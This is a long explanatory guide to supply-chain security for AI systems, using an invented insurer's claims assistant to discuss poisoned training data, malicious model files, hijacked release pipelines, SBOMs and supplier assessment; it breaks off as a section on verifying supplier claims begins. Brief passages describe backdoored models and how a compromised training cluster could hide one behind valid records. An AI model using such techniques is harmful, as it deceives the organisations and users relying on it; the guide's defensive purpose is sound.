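# Supply-chain security for AI systems: assessing suppliers, setting minimum standards and checking components

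## What an AI system's supply chain contains and how it is attacked

An AI supply chain is the data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and services that an organisation obtains from others to build and run an AI system. Supply-chain security aims to stop attackers from getting in through any of these and to keep the system running if one becomes unavailable. The field grew out of ordinary software, where programmers have built products from other people's code for decades, and it takes most of its methods from there. Many of these methods work for AI unchanged, but some work badly, mainly because a trained model is a different kind of object from a program.

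A hypothetical insurer wants a claims assistant, a program that reads customers' letters, sorts their photographs of damage, and drafts a recommendation for a claims handler. The insurer writes only a little of the program itself. A large language model processes the letters. It runs on the machines of an inference provider, a company that runs models for its customers and returns the outputs. A smaller model sorts the photographs. It is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it, and the insurer got it from a model hub, a public site for sharing models and datasets (Hugging Face is the best known). The companies and volunteers who provide these components are the insurer's suppliers. They have suppliers of their own, the insurer's sub-suppliers, most of which the insurer has never heard of.

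### The six components

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published guidance on the AI supply chain in October 2025 and reissued it in March 2026 jointly with security agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The revision kept the original structure. According to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), a short summary of the changes, the main additions concern revising an organisation's risk management, quarantining and testing outside data, and testing whether models perform as expected. The guidance is advisory, and each organisation decides which measures come first. It is written for organisations ranging from those that hand over their data and buy a finished system to those that train their own models.

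The agencies divide the supply chain into six components. For each component, the table gives an example from the claims assistant and a typical attack.

| Component | In the claims assistant | Characteristic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Photographs of damage, bought from a data company | Someone slips altered examples into the set, so that the model learns a wrong response (data poisoning) |
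| Models | The image model from the model hub | Someone uploads a model file containing malicious code, which runs when a program loads the file |
| Software | Ready-made code that connects the assistant to its models | Someone publishes a malicious version under the real name, or under a name almost like it |
| Infrastructure | Rented servers and storage, and the prepared system images from which programs start | An attacker alters a shared image, and every program that starts from it inherits the alteration |
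| Hardware | Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which models run | An attacker exploits a flaw in the chip's driver or firmware, the low-level software that controls it |
| Third-party services | The inference provider | An attacker breaks into the provider and takes what its customers sent, or uses its access to reach their systems |

The agencies treat infrastructure and hardware together. They regard most of the risk there as the same as for any computer system, with AI chips adding their own drivers and firmware. Data differs from the other parts of the supply chain because it can damage a model without an attacker, for example when a set of photographs is collected carelessly.

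### How software reaches the system

A programmer who needs a function for reading scanned letters usually installs a package instead of writing the function herself. A package is a bundle of code with a name and a version number. She gets it from a package registry, a public store of packages such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. The package usually needs other packages to work, and the installer fetches those too. Every package the program needs, directly or through others, is a dependency.

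*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) examines 48 open-source projects that together do every job in an AI system, from collecting data to serving answers. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies. Including indirect dependencies brings the total to 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code. Only 82.6 million of those lines belong to the 48 projects themselves, so there are nearly four lines of dependency code for each line of project code. A language model proposed candidate projects, and Cesarano and Monperrus kept only those whose use in production they could confirm. They did not follow the further dependencies of C and C++ components, so the true total for this set is higher. The insurer, which trains no large model, would need far fewer packages on its own machines, but its inference provider probably runs many of the rest.

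Developers usually keep a package's source code, the text that people write and read, in an online repository. A build and release pipeline, a series of automated steps, turns that code into a finished package and uploads it to the registry. To upload the package, the pipeline needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets a person or program act on a system. Anyone who steals the credential or takes control of the pipeline can publish under the developers' name.

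In 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a package for image-recognition models. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) describes how they exploited a flaw in the project's automation to publish versions that secretly installed cryptocurrency miners, programs that use a victim's computer to earn digital money. Some users reported that the package on PyPI did not look right, and developers of other programs that depended on it, including the image-generation tool ComfyUI, found the mining in their own products.

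Two checks can detect tampering between publisher and user. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing a single character of the file gives a different string. If the insurer has recorded the hash of the version it tested, it can refuse any file that does not match. A signature is cryptographic proof that a file came from the holder of a given key or identity and has not changed since it was signed. Neither helps against tampering before publication. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a hijacked pipeline puts a valid signature on malicious output. They attribute the early 2026 compromise of LiteLLM, a package that programs use to call many different models, to this kind of attack.

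### Why these methods cover models only in part

A buyer can read a package's source code, but a model file holds millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can tell what the model will do by reading them. The model may contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only on a particular input. The hash of the image model confirms that the insurer has the same file as everyone else who downloaded it, but does not show whether somebody trained a backdoor into it.

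Developers' reports suggest that this difference matters in practice. Nguyen and colleagues used a classifier to find 312,868 security-related posts on Hugging Face and on GitHub, the main site for sharing source code, then read 753 of them closely and sorted them into 32 kinds of problem and 24 kinds of solution. For problems with models and data, concrete fixes were scarce and often indirect. The study covers only public posts, so it leaves out repairs that companies make in private, but there is little reason to think that private repairs to models go much better.

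Users of ordinary software can also avoid relying on the publisher's word by rebuilding the software. If a project supports reproducible builds, the same source code in the same environment gives a bit-for-bit identical file, so an outsider can rebuild it and compare hashes. Training an AI model does not allow this check. Computers round numbers, so the order in which a GPU adds them slightly affects the result. That order varies from run to run, and the differences compound over millions of steps, so two runs of the same recipe on the same machines give different models. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that if attackers took over a training cluster and produced a model with a backdoor, the signed records of its production would still be in order. A rerun with a different hash would not be evidence of tampering, because the hashes would differ even without an attack.

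This partly conflicts with the joint guidance, in which the agencies recommend reproducible builds for models, with a checksum at the end. The advice works for steps that give the same output every time, such as cleaning the data or converting a finished model to another file format, but not for training. Cesarano and Monperrus propose checking the repeatable steps by hash, so that only the training has to be taken on trust.

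Developers also build models from other models. They may fine-tune an existing model (train it further on a smaller set of examples), train a small model to imitate a larger one, or merge several models by averaging their parameters. The new model can inherit flaws from any model used to make it. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, according to UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*, which relays a CNBC report. Moonshot AI was therefore a sub-supplier to Cursor's customers, whether or not they knew it.

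Tracing from a dataset to the models trained on it is harder still. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified about a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. It recommended withdrawing the models trained on that data where feasible, but nobody could produce a full list of them because no software linked the dataset to those models. Ordinary software differs in that an outsider can, at least in principle, rebuild a program from its declared components and so test whether the declaration is true. Cesarano and Monperrus draw a different contrast, writing that each file in ordinary software has a single parent, but this seems overstated, since nearly every program draws on many packages.

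With a hosted model, the insurer has no file to hash. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% over three months, and they describe customers as having no earlier version to go back to. That is not true of every provider. OpenAI, for one, offers dated versions that a customer can name in each request, but providers also retire these. OpenAI gave six months' notice that GPT-5 and o3 would leave its programming interface on 11 December 2026, and versions that customers had fine-tuned stop on the same day, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). Google chose instead to send requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash to newer models from 1 December, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). The customer's program keeps running, but its answers, speed and cost change.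 Google's approach is more awkward for an insurer, because somebody will notice an error message, while a slightly more generous reading of water-damage claims could go unnoticed for months.

### Three routes of harm

An attacker can deliberately alter a component so that installing it harms the insurer. Examples include the Ultralytics case and the roughly one hundred models with malicious code that researchers found on Hugging Face in February 2024. Checking components before use is the natural defence.

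An attacker who breaks into a supplier can take the customer records or credentials it holds without changing anything on the insurer's machines. Checking packages doesn't prevent this, so the insurer's protection depends on how little it shared with the supplier. An attacker can also combine the two routes by using access to a supplier to alter what it ships.

Break-ins at suppliers account for a large share of the people whose data leaks. Kroll's *7 out of 10 Individuals Hit by Data Breaches Via Third Party* (2026) puts the share at 69%, counting only people affected by incidents that the advisory firm handled between June 2025 and June 2026. A few huge cases can dominate a count of people. Technology companies made up 6% of Kroll's cases but 60% of the individuals affected, according to Help Net Security's *Breach victims discover their data was held by companies they’ve never heard of*.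 Counting breaches gives a lower number. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) puts the share of breaches involving third parties at 48%, based on data from 2025. Both figures cover breaches of every sort, so neither measures the risk to AI systems in particular.

The supply chain also includes suppliers' own suppliers. Help Net Security gives the example of the attacks on MOVEit, a file-transfer program, which exposed some organisations that used it themselves and others because a company handling their data used it.

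Finally, a supplier can fail or withdraw without being attacked. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI told SpaceX, which had just bought Cursor, that it would stop supplying models to the tool on 12 November. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (OpenAI, 2026) explained that OpenAI could not be confident that the new owner would respect its terms of service, and that it was giving the longest notice the contract provided for. On 12 November OpenAI extended access without naming a new date, and on 2 December it announced an agreement to keep supplying the models, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. For three months, anyone who relied on those models through Cursor had reason to prepare to lose them. European law would have been little help, because the EU's rules on switching cloud providers protect customers who want to leave but do not cover those whose provider withdraws,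 as The Next Web noted in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026).

### What a buyer can check in infrastructure and hardware

The insurer can check a fair amount if it runs its image model on its own GPU server. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise accepting only signed drivers and firmware, so that the machine rejects altered updates. They also recommend verified boot, in which each stage of start-up checks the next before handing over control, and a separate network for administering the machines, with its own logins and audit records. Firmware needs updating like any other software. A new GPU driver can change a model's numerical results even if the model file has not changed, so the insurer should rerun its tests after an update.

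On rented machines, the insurer shares equipment with the provider's other customers and relies on the provider to keep them isolated from one another. The insurer can ask how the provider does this, pay for dedicated machines, and demand the right to audit, but it will rarely be able to test the isolation itself.

Hardware attestation narrows this gap somewhat. Some processors contain a secret key from the factory. At startup, they hash the firmware and software they have loaded and sign the hashes with that key. The customer compares the signed hashes with the expected ones and sends its data only if they match. A match is evidence of which software is running, but not of whether the model it loads has a backdoor. Cesarano and Monperrus consider the technique promising but not yet available at the scale of the largest training runs, and they warn that attestation in general moves trust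 to whoever does the attesting.

Hardware attestation requires the customer to trust the chip's manufacturer. The customer has to believe that the design is sound, that the factory followed it, and that nobody has copied the attestation keys. A customer such as an insurer cannot open a GPU and search it for a hidden circuit, and its cloud provider is hardly more able to do so.

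## Listing the components and suppliers of an AI system

Before the insurer can check its suppliers or limit their access, it needs a list of its claims assistant's components and who provides each one. In this invented example, the assistant has several suppliers besides those of its two models. A contractor fine-tuned the image model on photographs of damaged cars and houses. A data-labelling firm paid people to mark what each photograph shows. A gateway library, a package similar to LiteLLM, passes requests to the large language model at the inference provider. An agent framework lets that model work through a claim in several steps and call other programs, known as tools. One tool is a document connector, which the model uses to search the insurer's policy documents.

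### Drawing up the inventory

The best starting point for the list is the running system. Design documents show what the developers meant to use, and purchasing records leave out free components, which include most packages and open-weight models. Purchasing records also miss AI that comes as part of another product. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) describes a tablet for medical records that gains an AI-enhanced keyboard through an update, which the user may not notice.

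An administrator at the insurer therefore lists the packages on its machines, the model files that programs load, the outside addresses the assistant connects to, and the credentials it uses. She needs the addresses and credentials to find hosted services, which leave no files on the machines. She then compares the list with the source code. A running package that no source file mentions may have come with a system image, or somebody may have installed it by hand and forgotten about it.

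For each component, the assessor records the exact version, the supplier, and the supplier's own suppliers as far as she can find them. The version of a file should include a hash, but for a hosted model the most she can get is a dated version name.

Finding the suppliers behind a supplier is harder, and Sheh and Geappen offer a method for people without much AI expertise. They divide the supply chain into data, models, programs and infrastructure, and ask who fills each role. Data has creators, hosts (who store it), aggregators (who define the collection) and users. Models have creators, hosts and users. Programs and infrastructure have developers, integrators (who set them up), hosts and users. A company can fill more than one role and can share a role with other companies.

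Sheh and Geappen give the example of a hospital negotiating a contract for a chatbot to advise its doctors. The hospital talks mainly to the integrator that configures the chatbot, but by using the method it also identifies the program's developers and hosts, and then the model's creators. Once it knows which model it is getting, it can watch for announcements of problems with that model. If the chatbot reads live admissions records, the hospital learns that it is itself a data creator, and that software often needs cleaner records than people do. The chatbot might also switch silently to a general model whenever the medical one is unavailable, so the hospital can require it to show when this happens. Sheh and Geappen have not yet tested whether people find more with the method than they would without it, but it takes little effort to try. For the insurer, the method replaces "the photographs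 came from a data company" with separate questions about who took, stored, chose and labelled them.

A shortened version of the insurer's inventory might look like this:

| Component | Version on record | Supplier | Suppliers behind it | If the insurer must do without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Dated version name, no hash | Inference provider | The model's maker; a cloud company, name withheld | Assistant stops |
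| Image model | Hash of the model file | Contractor | Maker of the original model; model hub | Staff sort photographs by hand |
| Gateway library | 2.4.1, with hash | Volunteer project, through PyPI | Authors of 70 further packages | Assistant stops |
| Agent framework | 1.9.0, with hash | Software company, through PyPI | Authors of 140 further packages | Assistant stops |
| Document connector | None; the vendor updates it without notice | Small software firm | Its cloud company | Drafts lack the policy terms |
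| Labelled photographs | Delivery date and hash | Data-labelling firm | Data company; freelance labellers | Nothing at first, but retraining stops |

The gap in the connector's row is useful because it shows that the insurer could not say which version it was running on a given day.

### Single points of failure

A single point of failure is a component whose loss stops the whole system. The last column of the inventory shows three: the language model, the gateway library and the agent framework. Unlike a hosted model, a package installed on the insurer's machines cannot disappear on its own, but the insurer may have to remove it within the hour if attackers have compromised the installed version.

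A list is more useful if it records how long each component or supplier would take to replace. The insurer might switch inference providers in a few days if another one offers the same model, but rebuilding the assistant around a different agent framework could take months.

Adding a second supplier does not always remove a single point of failure. If the insurer signs up with another inference provider, both providers may rent their machines from the same cloud company, or requests to both may pass through the same gateway library. Sheh and Geappen cite an analysis by Gambacorta and Shreeti for the Bank for International Settlements, which found few alternatives to Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia relies on a single manufacturer, TSMC. The insurer can't change that, but it shouldn't count two providers as independent in a chip shortage.

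Concentration also makes break-ins more damaging. The gateway library holds the insurer's credentials for every model provider, so an attacker who controls it gets all of them. The insurer then uses these marks to rank its suppliers and decide how closely to examine each one.

### The software bill of materials

The insurer can make a six-row table by hand, but for several hundred packages it needs a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. One program generates the list, and another compares it with a database of known vulnerabilities.

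The current baseline is CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the US cybersecurity agency published in July 2026 with 17 other agencies, most of them outside the United States. It is advisory and replaces a 2021 list by another US agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). The 2026 list has 17 data fields, eight of which describe each component: name, producer, version, identifiers, hash value, hash algorithm, licence and dependency relationship (which component needs which). The other nine describe the SBOM itself: its author, the author's signature, its version, the time of the last update, the tool's name and version, the format's name and version, and the generation context.

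The 2021 list had only seven fields. The new fields include the hash, the licence, the signature and the generation context, which records whether the author made the component list before, during or after the build. The generation context matters because a component list made from source code can differ from one made from the finished program.

CISA and its partners also changed some of the old rules:

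- "Supplier name" became "component producer", because people could not agree whether a distributor counted as the supplier.
- In 2021 an SBOM had to cover only the top-level dependencies. It should now cover all components, including indirect ones.
- Authors must now distinguish between information they do not have and information they are withholding. The insurer's table does this for the cloud company behind its inference provider.

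As before, each new version of the software should come with a new SBOM.

### The G7's additions for AI

CISA's fields apply to AI software but don't cover training or datasets. To fill this gap, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, in which the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries work with the European Commission, published *Software Bill of Materials for AI: Minimum Elements* in May 2026. This kind of SBOM, usually called an AI SBOM or AIBOM, supplements the ordinary SBOM and has 50 fields in seven clusters.

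| Cluster | Fields | In the claims assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | CISA's nine fields about the SBOM itself; dependency relationship | Made after the build, by the insurer |
| System level properties | Name, components, producer, version, timestamp, data flow, data usage, input and output properties, intended application area | Letters go to the inference provider, and drafts come back |
| Models | Name, identifier, version, timestamp, producer, description, hash value, hash algorithm, properties, input and output properties, training properties, licence, external references | The image model's file hash and the model it came from |
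| Dataset properties | Name, description, content, identifier, hash, provenance, statistical properties, sensitivity, dependency relationship, licence | Photographs that may show number plates |
| Infrastructure | Software, hardware | GPU driver, and a link to a list of hardware parts |
| Security properties | Security controls, compliance, cybersecurity policy information, vulnerability referencing | Filters on what the model may receive and return |
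| Key performance indicators | Security metrics, operational performance | Resistance to manipulated letters; hours of downtime |

The model description field should include the earlier models that the model came from. The data usage field covers whether a supplier trains on the data its customers send. An insurer handling medical letters, for example, will want to know this before anything else in the table.

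The working group considered a field for how much an AI system decides on its own, but left it out because countries may deal with the question differently, for instance through safety requirements. That seems a pity, since an attacker can do more harm by compromising an assistant that pays claims than one that only drafts them. The insurer can add the field to its own inventory.

The G7 elements are voluntary too. The law firm Morgan Lewis expects requests for AI SBOMs to become more common in sales to companies and governments (*US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements*, 2026).

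### CycloneDX and SPDX

Two formats dominate. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a foundation for software security, and SPDX from the Linux Foundation. CISA advises organisations to accept either.

A CycloneDX file usually contains a list of components, metadata about that list, and the dependencies between the components. Each component normally has a package URL, a short string that gives its registry, name and version. The insurer's gateway library would have one like `pkg:pypi/example-gateway@2.4.1`. Models have their own component type, and the author can attach a model card that describes the model's purpose, performance and limits.

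SPDX records much the same information in the form of packages and relationships (statements such as "A depends on B"). Version 3.0 added package types for AI models and datasets. However, *Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) reports that GitHub still exports its SBOMs in version 2.3, which has no proper place for a dataset.

The G7 group left the technical implementation to others and did not map its fields to either format. An author can store almost any field as a free-form note, but another company's program may not be able to process it.

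### Components that the generators miss

Most organisations make SBOMs with free tools that read a project's files. In *Mind the Gap*, Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026) ran three popular tools on 2,050 JavaScript projects and 1,276 Rust projects. They compared the results with each project's lockfile, which records the exact version of every direct and indirect dependency. In the Rust projects, Syft found all the packages, cdxgen 99% and Trivy 84%. In the JavaScript projects, cdxgen found 99%, but Syft found 44% and Trivy 33%.

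The figures are low mainly because Syft and Trivy leave out development dependencies, which programmers need for building and testing but which the finished program does not use. This is reasonable for a customer who only runs the program, but attackers have also broken into systems through development packages. Syft is inconsistent, leaving these packages out for one JavaScript installer but including them for two others. Without a lockfile, Syft and Trivy produced an empty SBOM, which a hurried reader could take to mean that the program has no dependencies.

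The results for Python matter more here, because most AI software uses it. Bhuiyan and colleagues tested four generators against reference lists for Python, Java and JavaScript projects. The best one on Python, Microsoft's SBOM Tool, found 66% of the components, and only 44% of what it listed was correct. On Java, the same tool found 98% of the components, and 79% of what it listed was correct. One cause is that Python developers often name a package without a version. Of 9,575 Python entries without a version in GitHub's lists, 62% came from requirements files that gave none. The insurer can fix this in its own code by pinning, which means specifying one exact version of each dependency.

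These figures are hard to reconcile with guidance from CISA and its partners, who write that data quality has improved enough since 2021 for recipients to expect accurate SBOMs. They also want recipients to be able to conclude that a new vulnerability does not affect them if the SBOM does not list the vulnerable component. With a third of the Python components missing, that conclusion is unsafe. Finding a component on the list is more useful, since an administrator can check a false alarm in a few minutes.

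The generators are weakest at identifying suppliers. In tests by Prado and colleagues, none of the three tools filled in the supplier field for any component. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) also found poor accuracy for suppliers and licences. The insurer will have to enter both in its inventory by hand.

An attacker can also exploit the tools that generate an SBOM. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a literature review, describes attacks that make programs misread a project's files, which could let an attacker alter the SBOM's contents.

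### Models whose makers disclose little

The gaps are larger for AI models. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used OWASP's generator to make AI SBOMs in CycloneDX for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, each with more than 100 downloads. The generator scores completeness out of 100, and the average score was 54 and the highest 69. Only 39% of the SBOMs named a dataset, 17% mentioned technical limitations, and 10% had a safety assessment. Nearly all had a description, but only 211 (0.22%) had one that was more than a placeholder.

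Some of this is probably due to the generator. Several fields, including intended use, were empty in all 97,940 lists, although some publishers describe intended use on their model pages. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the tool extracts information may influence the results. A low score does not prove that the publisher disclosed nothing, so the insurer should read the model's page before rejecting the model.

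These are at least open-weight models. For its hosted language model, the insurer can fill in the name, the maker, the version and the types of input and output, but not the hash, and it will know little about the training data. Sheh and Geappen write that most makers of large general-purpose models take a "trust us" approach and allow little or no tracing of their own suppliers. The insurer's best option is to mark these fields as withheld and ask the provider for them during contract negotiations. If the provider refuses, the insurer still learns which risks it is accepting without evidence.

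### Tools that an agent picks up while running

The model may use the agent framework to fetch a new tool or install a package while processing a claim, if the insurer allows this. An SBOM from the previous week won't list the new tool or package.

Reichmann, Krane and colleagues (2026), in *Poking Around in the Dark*, tested five tools that generate component lists on six programming languages. The tools reliably found components installed through a package manager, but missed almost all of those added when the software is built or while it runs. The tests used conventional programs, so applying the result to agents is an inference. Agents probably make this gap worse, because the developers of a conventional program decide in advance what it can load.

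Authorities disagree on what counts as a component, and better tools would not resolve this. Reichmann and colleagues conclude from their reading that Germany's federal security office counts code that loads at run time, but that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act does not. Reichmann and colleagues propose counting any outside part that ships as executable code or executes at run time. This definition would include an agent's tools, but arguably not a model file that contains only numbers, so an insurer that adopts it would still need the G7's fields for models.

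The insurer can configure the framework to log every tool call and installation, and add anything new to the inventory each day. It can also restrict the assistant to a list of approved tools. Sheh and Geappen suggest a similar restriction for the hospital, which could limit its chatbot to a given list of data sources. Restricting tools is better than logging them where the work allows it, because a log shows a malicious tool only after the model has used it.

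### Whether anyone uses the lists

Critics often say that companies produce SBOMs to satisfy a rule or a customer, and that nobody then looks at them. Some evidence supports this. Xia and colleagues interviewed and surveyed practitioners and, according to a review by Bhuiyan and colleagues, found limited adoption and weak tools for reading SBOMs and acting on them. In a 2022 Linux Foundation survey of 412 organisations, many were unsure how to produce SBOMs or what to do with them, though the tools have improved since.

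A company can also comply with some official rules by having a component list, even if it never searches the list. According to Morgan Lewis, the US Commerce Department first wanted importers of certain connected-vehicle hardware to file a bill of materials every year. After complaints that the information was sensitive, it instead required importers to provide records of due diligence on request, which can take the form of an SBOM.

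The main reply is that SBOMs help organisations respond when a serious flaw turns up in a component that thousands of products contain. Log4Shell was a flaw of this kind in a widely used logging component. Reichmann and colleagues note that a fix was available after 16 days, but a US government review board thought the flaw could persist for "a decade or longer", because organisations struggled to find every affected system. CISA and its partners argue that an organisation with SBOMs can look up which of its systems contain the component and so respond much faster, though they don't measure the time saved. They also point to security advisories in formats such as VEX, in which a producer states whether a flaw in a component affects its product, so that customers don't chase false alarms.

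The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since the G7 group itself writes that an AI SBOM is not sufficient on its own and that organisations have to connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. The insurer therefore has good reason to generate an SBOM for the claims assistant at every release, since the tools are free and a scanner can check the list every night. Collecting SBOMs from all its suppliers is less useful until it has a program that can load and search them. It would do better to start with the gateway library and the agent framework, because a compromise of either would stop the assistant.

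## Ranking and assessing suppliers

The claims assistant has six main suppliers, and the insurer as a whole has many more. Suppose that 40 suppliers hold some of the insurer's data or can reach its machines, and that each has a 3% chance of a breach each year, independently of the others. The chance of no breaches in a year is 0.97 to the power of 40, or about 30%, so the chance of at least one is about 70%. The 3% is an assumption, but halving it still leaves a chance of about 45%. The insurer can lower this chance by choosing its suppliers well, but it should expect a breach at one of them and work out beforehand which would do the most harm.

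Real breaches are not independent, because suppliers share sub-suppliers. In the extreme case, all 40 suppliers depend on one cloud company and only a break-in there can harm them. The chance of any breach in a year is then 3%, but a breach would affect all 40 at once. The insurer's position lies somewhere between this case and full independence.

### The procedure

Third-party risk management is the routine by which an organisation ranks, assesses, contracts with, monitors and leaves its suppliers. The part that concerns assessment has five steps:

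1. Rank the suppliers by the harm that a break-in or failure at each could do.
2. Assess each supplier, thoroughly if it ranks high and briefly if it ranks low.
3. Decide whether to use the supplier, and on what conditions.
4. Record the risk that remains and who accepted it.
5. Reassess at set intervals and after any important change.

The usual reference is Special Publication 800-161 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST wrote it for federal agencies, but companies use it too. It divides risk management into framing (deciding what to protect and how much risk to tolerate), assessing, responding and monitoring. NIST recommends ranking suppliers through a criticality analysis, in which the organisation identifies the systems and components whose loss would do most damage and then concentrates on their suppliers. It expects senior managers, the heads of business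 units and the people who run each system to share the work. The insurer, for example, needs an engineer to identify what the gateway library can reach and the claims department to say how long it can manage without the assistant.

Many organisations send all their suppliers the same long questionnaire without ranking them first. Rokas Muraška, chief security and risk officer of the payments company Paystrax, said at an Infosecurity Magazine webinar in November 2026 that when 200 suppliers each answer 200 questions, nobody has time to follow up the 40,000 answers.

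### Ranking the insurer's suppliers

The insurer scores each supplier from 0 to 3 on three questions: how much sensitive data the supplier holds, how much of the insurer's systems its staff or code can reach, and how hard it is to replace. On the last question, 1 means replacement would take days, 2 means weeks and 3 means months. The scores below are invented for illustration, and another assessor could reasonably set several of them a point higher or lower.

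| Supplier | Data held | Access granted | Difficulty of replacement | Total | Total if data counts double | Total if access counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent framework's maker | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Inference provider | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Image-model contractor | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Gateway library's volunteers | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Document connector's maker | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
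| Data-labelling firm | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

With equal weights, the maker of the agent framework ranks first. If the insurer worries most about leaked medical letters and doubles the weight on data, the inference provider ranks first and the gateway library last. If it doubles the weight on access instead, the gateway library ranks second.

Ranking suppliers by total score can hide a serious risk. The gateway library falls to last place, although its code handles the credentials for every model provider. Its volunteers hold none of the insurer's data, so it scores zero for data, and multiplying the scores instead of adding them would reduce its overall score to zero. The insurer can avoid this by fully assessing any supplier with a 3 in any column, whatever its total. The agent framework, the inference provider and the gateway library would then get a full assessment, and the contractor,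 the connector and the labelling firm would get a shorter one.

In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) scored the security controls of five open-source AI projects from 0 to 3, then raised a selected group of controls to 3 and scored the projects again. The summary figures improved (from 324 to 266 in one project), but the worst single risk did not change because it depended on controls outside the group.

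The scores deliberately leave out likelihood at this stage because the insurer knows a good deal about what a supplier can access but very little about how well the supplier defends itself. The assessment is meant to provide the information about defences.

### Shared questionnaires

Shared questionnaires let a supplier prepare its answers once instead of answering different questions from each customer. Shared Assessments, a membership organisation, publishes the Standardized Information Gathering questionnaire (SIG) and updates it every year. It covers a supplier's whole operation, including staff vetting, physical security, access control, privacy, incident response and continuity plans. Customers that have ranked their suppliers can send the long version to critical ones and the short version to the rest.

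The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes the Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (CAIQ) for cloud services. Its yes-or-no questions follow the Alliance's catalogue of cloud controls, such as encryption, key management, logging and separation between customers. The provider also states whether it or the customer is responsible for each control. Many providers post their completed CAIQ in a public registry, so the insurer can often read the answers before contacting the provider.

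The Alliance added an AI version, the AI-CAIQ, in 2025. It follows a wider catalogue that includes a section on model security, and it distinguishes between companies that make a model, host it or build an application on it. For the claims assistant, the insurer would want the AI-CAIQ from the inference provider and the short SIG from the labelling firm. Neither is much use for the gateway library, because its volunteers have no contract with the insurer and no reason to answer. The assessor has to check for herself how many people can publish a release, how quickly the volunteers fix reported flaws, and whether they sign their releases.

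### What to ask AI suppliers

A company that trains models may change its product substantially between releases and may have uses for customer data beyond providing the service. Standard questionnaires don't account for either possibility. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, the New Zealand edition of the joint guidance, gives a key question for each risk, such as how an organisation knows that nobody has maliciously modified its model. The agencies intend these questions to inform what buyers ask their vendors. Four topics matter most for the insurer.

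| Topic | Questions for the supplier | What would support the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Training on customer data | Do you train or evaluate any model on what we send? How long do you keep it, who can read it, and in which country? | The contract term, the account setting that controls it, and the retention period for logs |
| Origin of the model | Which model is this, and which earlier models did you make it from? Where did the training data come from, and how did you check it for tampering? | An AI SBOM, or the model's hash and documentation |
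| Changes to the model | Will you tell us before you change the model, its instructions or its filters? How long can we stay on the old version? | Dated versions, and a record of past notices |
| Sub-suppliers | Who else handles our data or runs part of the service? Will you tell us when that list changes, or when one of them has a breach? | A current list with the function of each company |

Three of the four come more or less directly from the guidance. The agencies advise buyers to find out which vendors can access their data and how those vendors use it, to consider contract terms that restrict its use for training, to choose models with documented training sources, and to identify subcontractors. They also want suppliers to report incidents as soon as they discover them. The agencies don't explicitly recommend asking for notice of model changes, but they advise testing every new version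 before approving it, which the insurer can do only if it knows about the new version.

That question also covers products that gain AI features after purchase. At the same webinar, Rūta Želvytė, who manages risk at Nord Security, said her company sometimes gets no notification when a vendor adds an AI feature, and that smaller vendors tend to mention it only on their blogs. The document connector's maker is one such vendor. If it starts sending search queries to a language model of its own, the insurer will have a new sub-supplier with access to claim details.

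Asking suppliers about their sub-suppliers doesn't reveal every dependency. In March 2026, the AI data company Mercor installed a compromised version of LiteLLM that was available for 40 minutes, and Mercor later reported a breach (Hinton, 2026, *One In Three AI Suppliers Flagged For Critical Flaws*). A list of Mercor's subcontractors would probably not have included LiteLLM, a free package. A customer needs the supplier's SBOM to find such dependencies.

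### Answers, documents, scans and tests

Suppose the inference provider tells the insurer that it deletes customers' letters after 30 days and that nobody outside the company sees them. The insurer can check these claims in four ways, which differ a lot in cost and in how much they prove.

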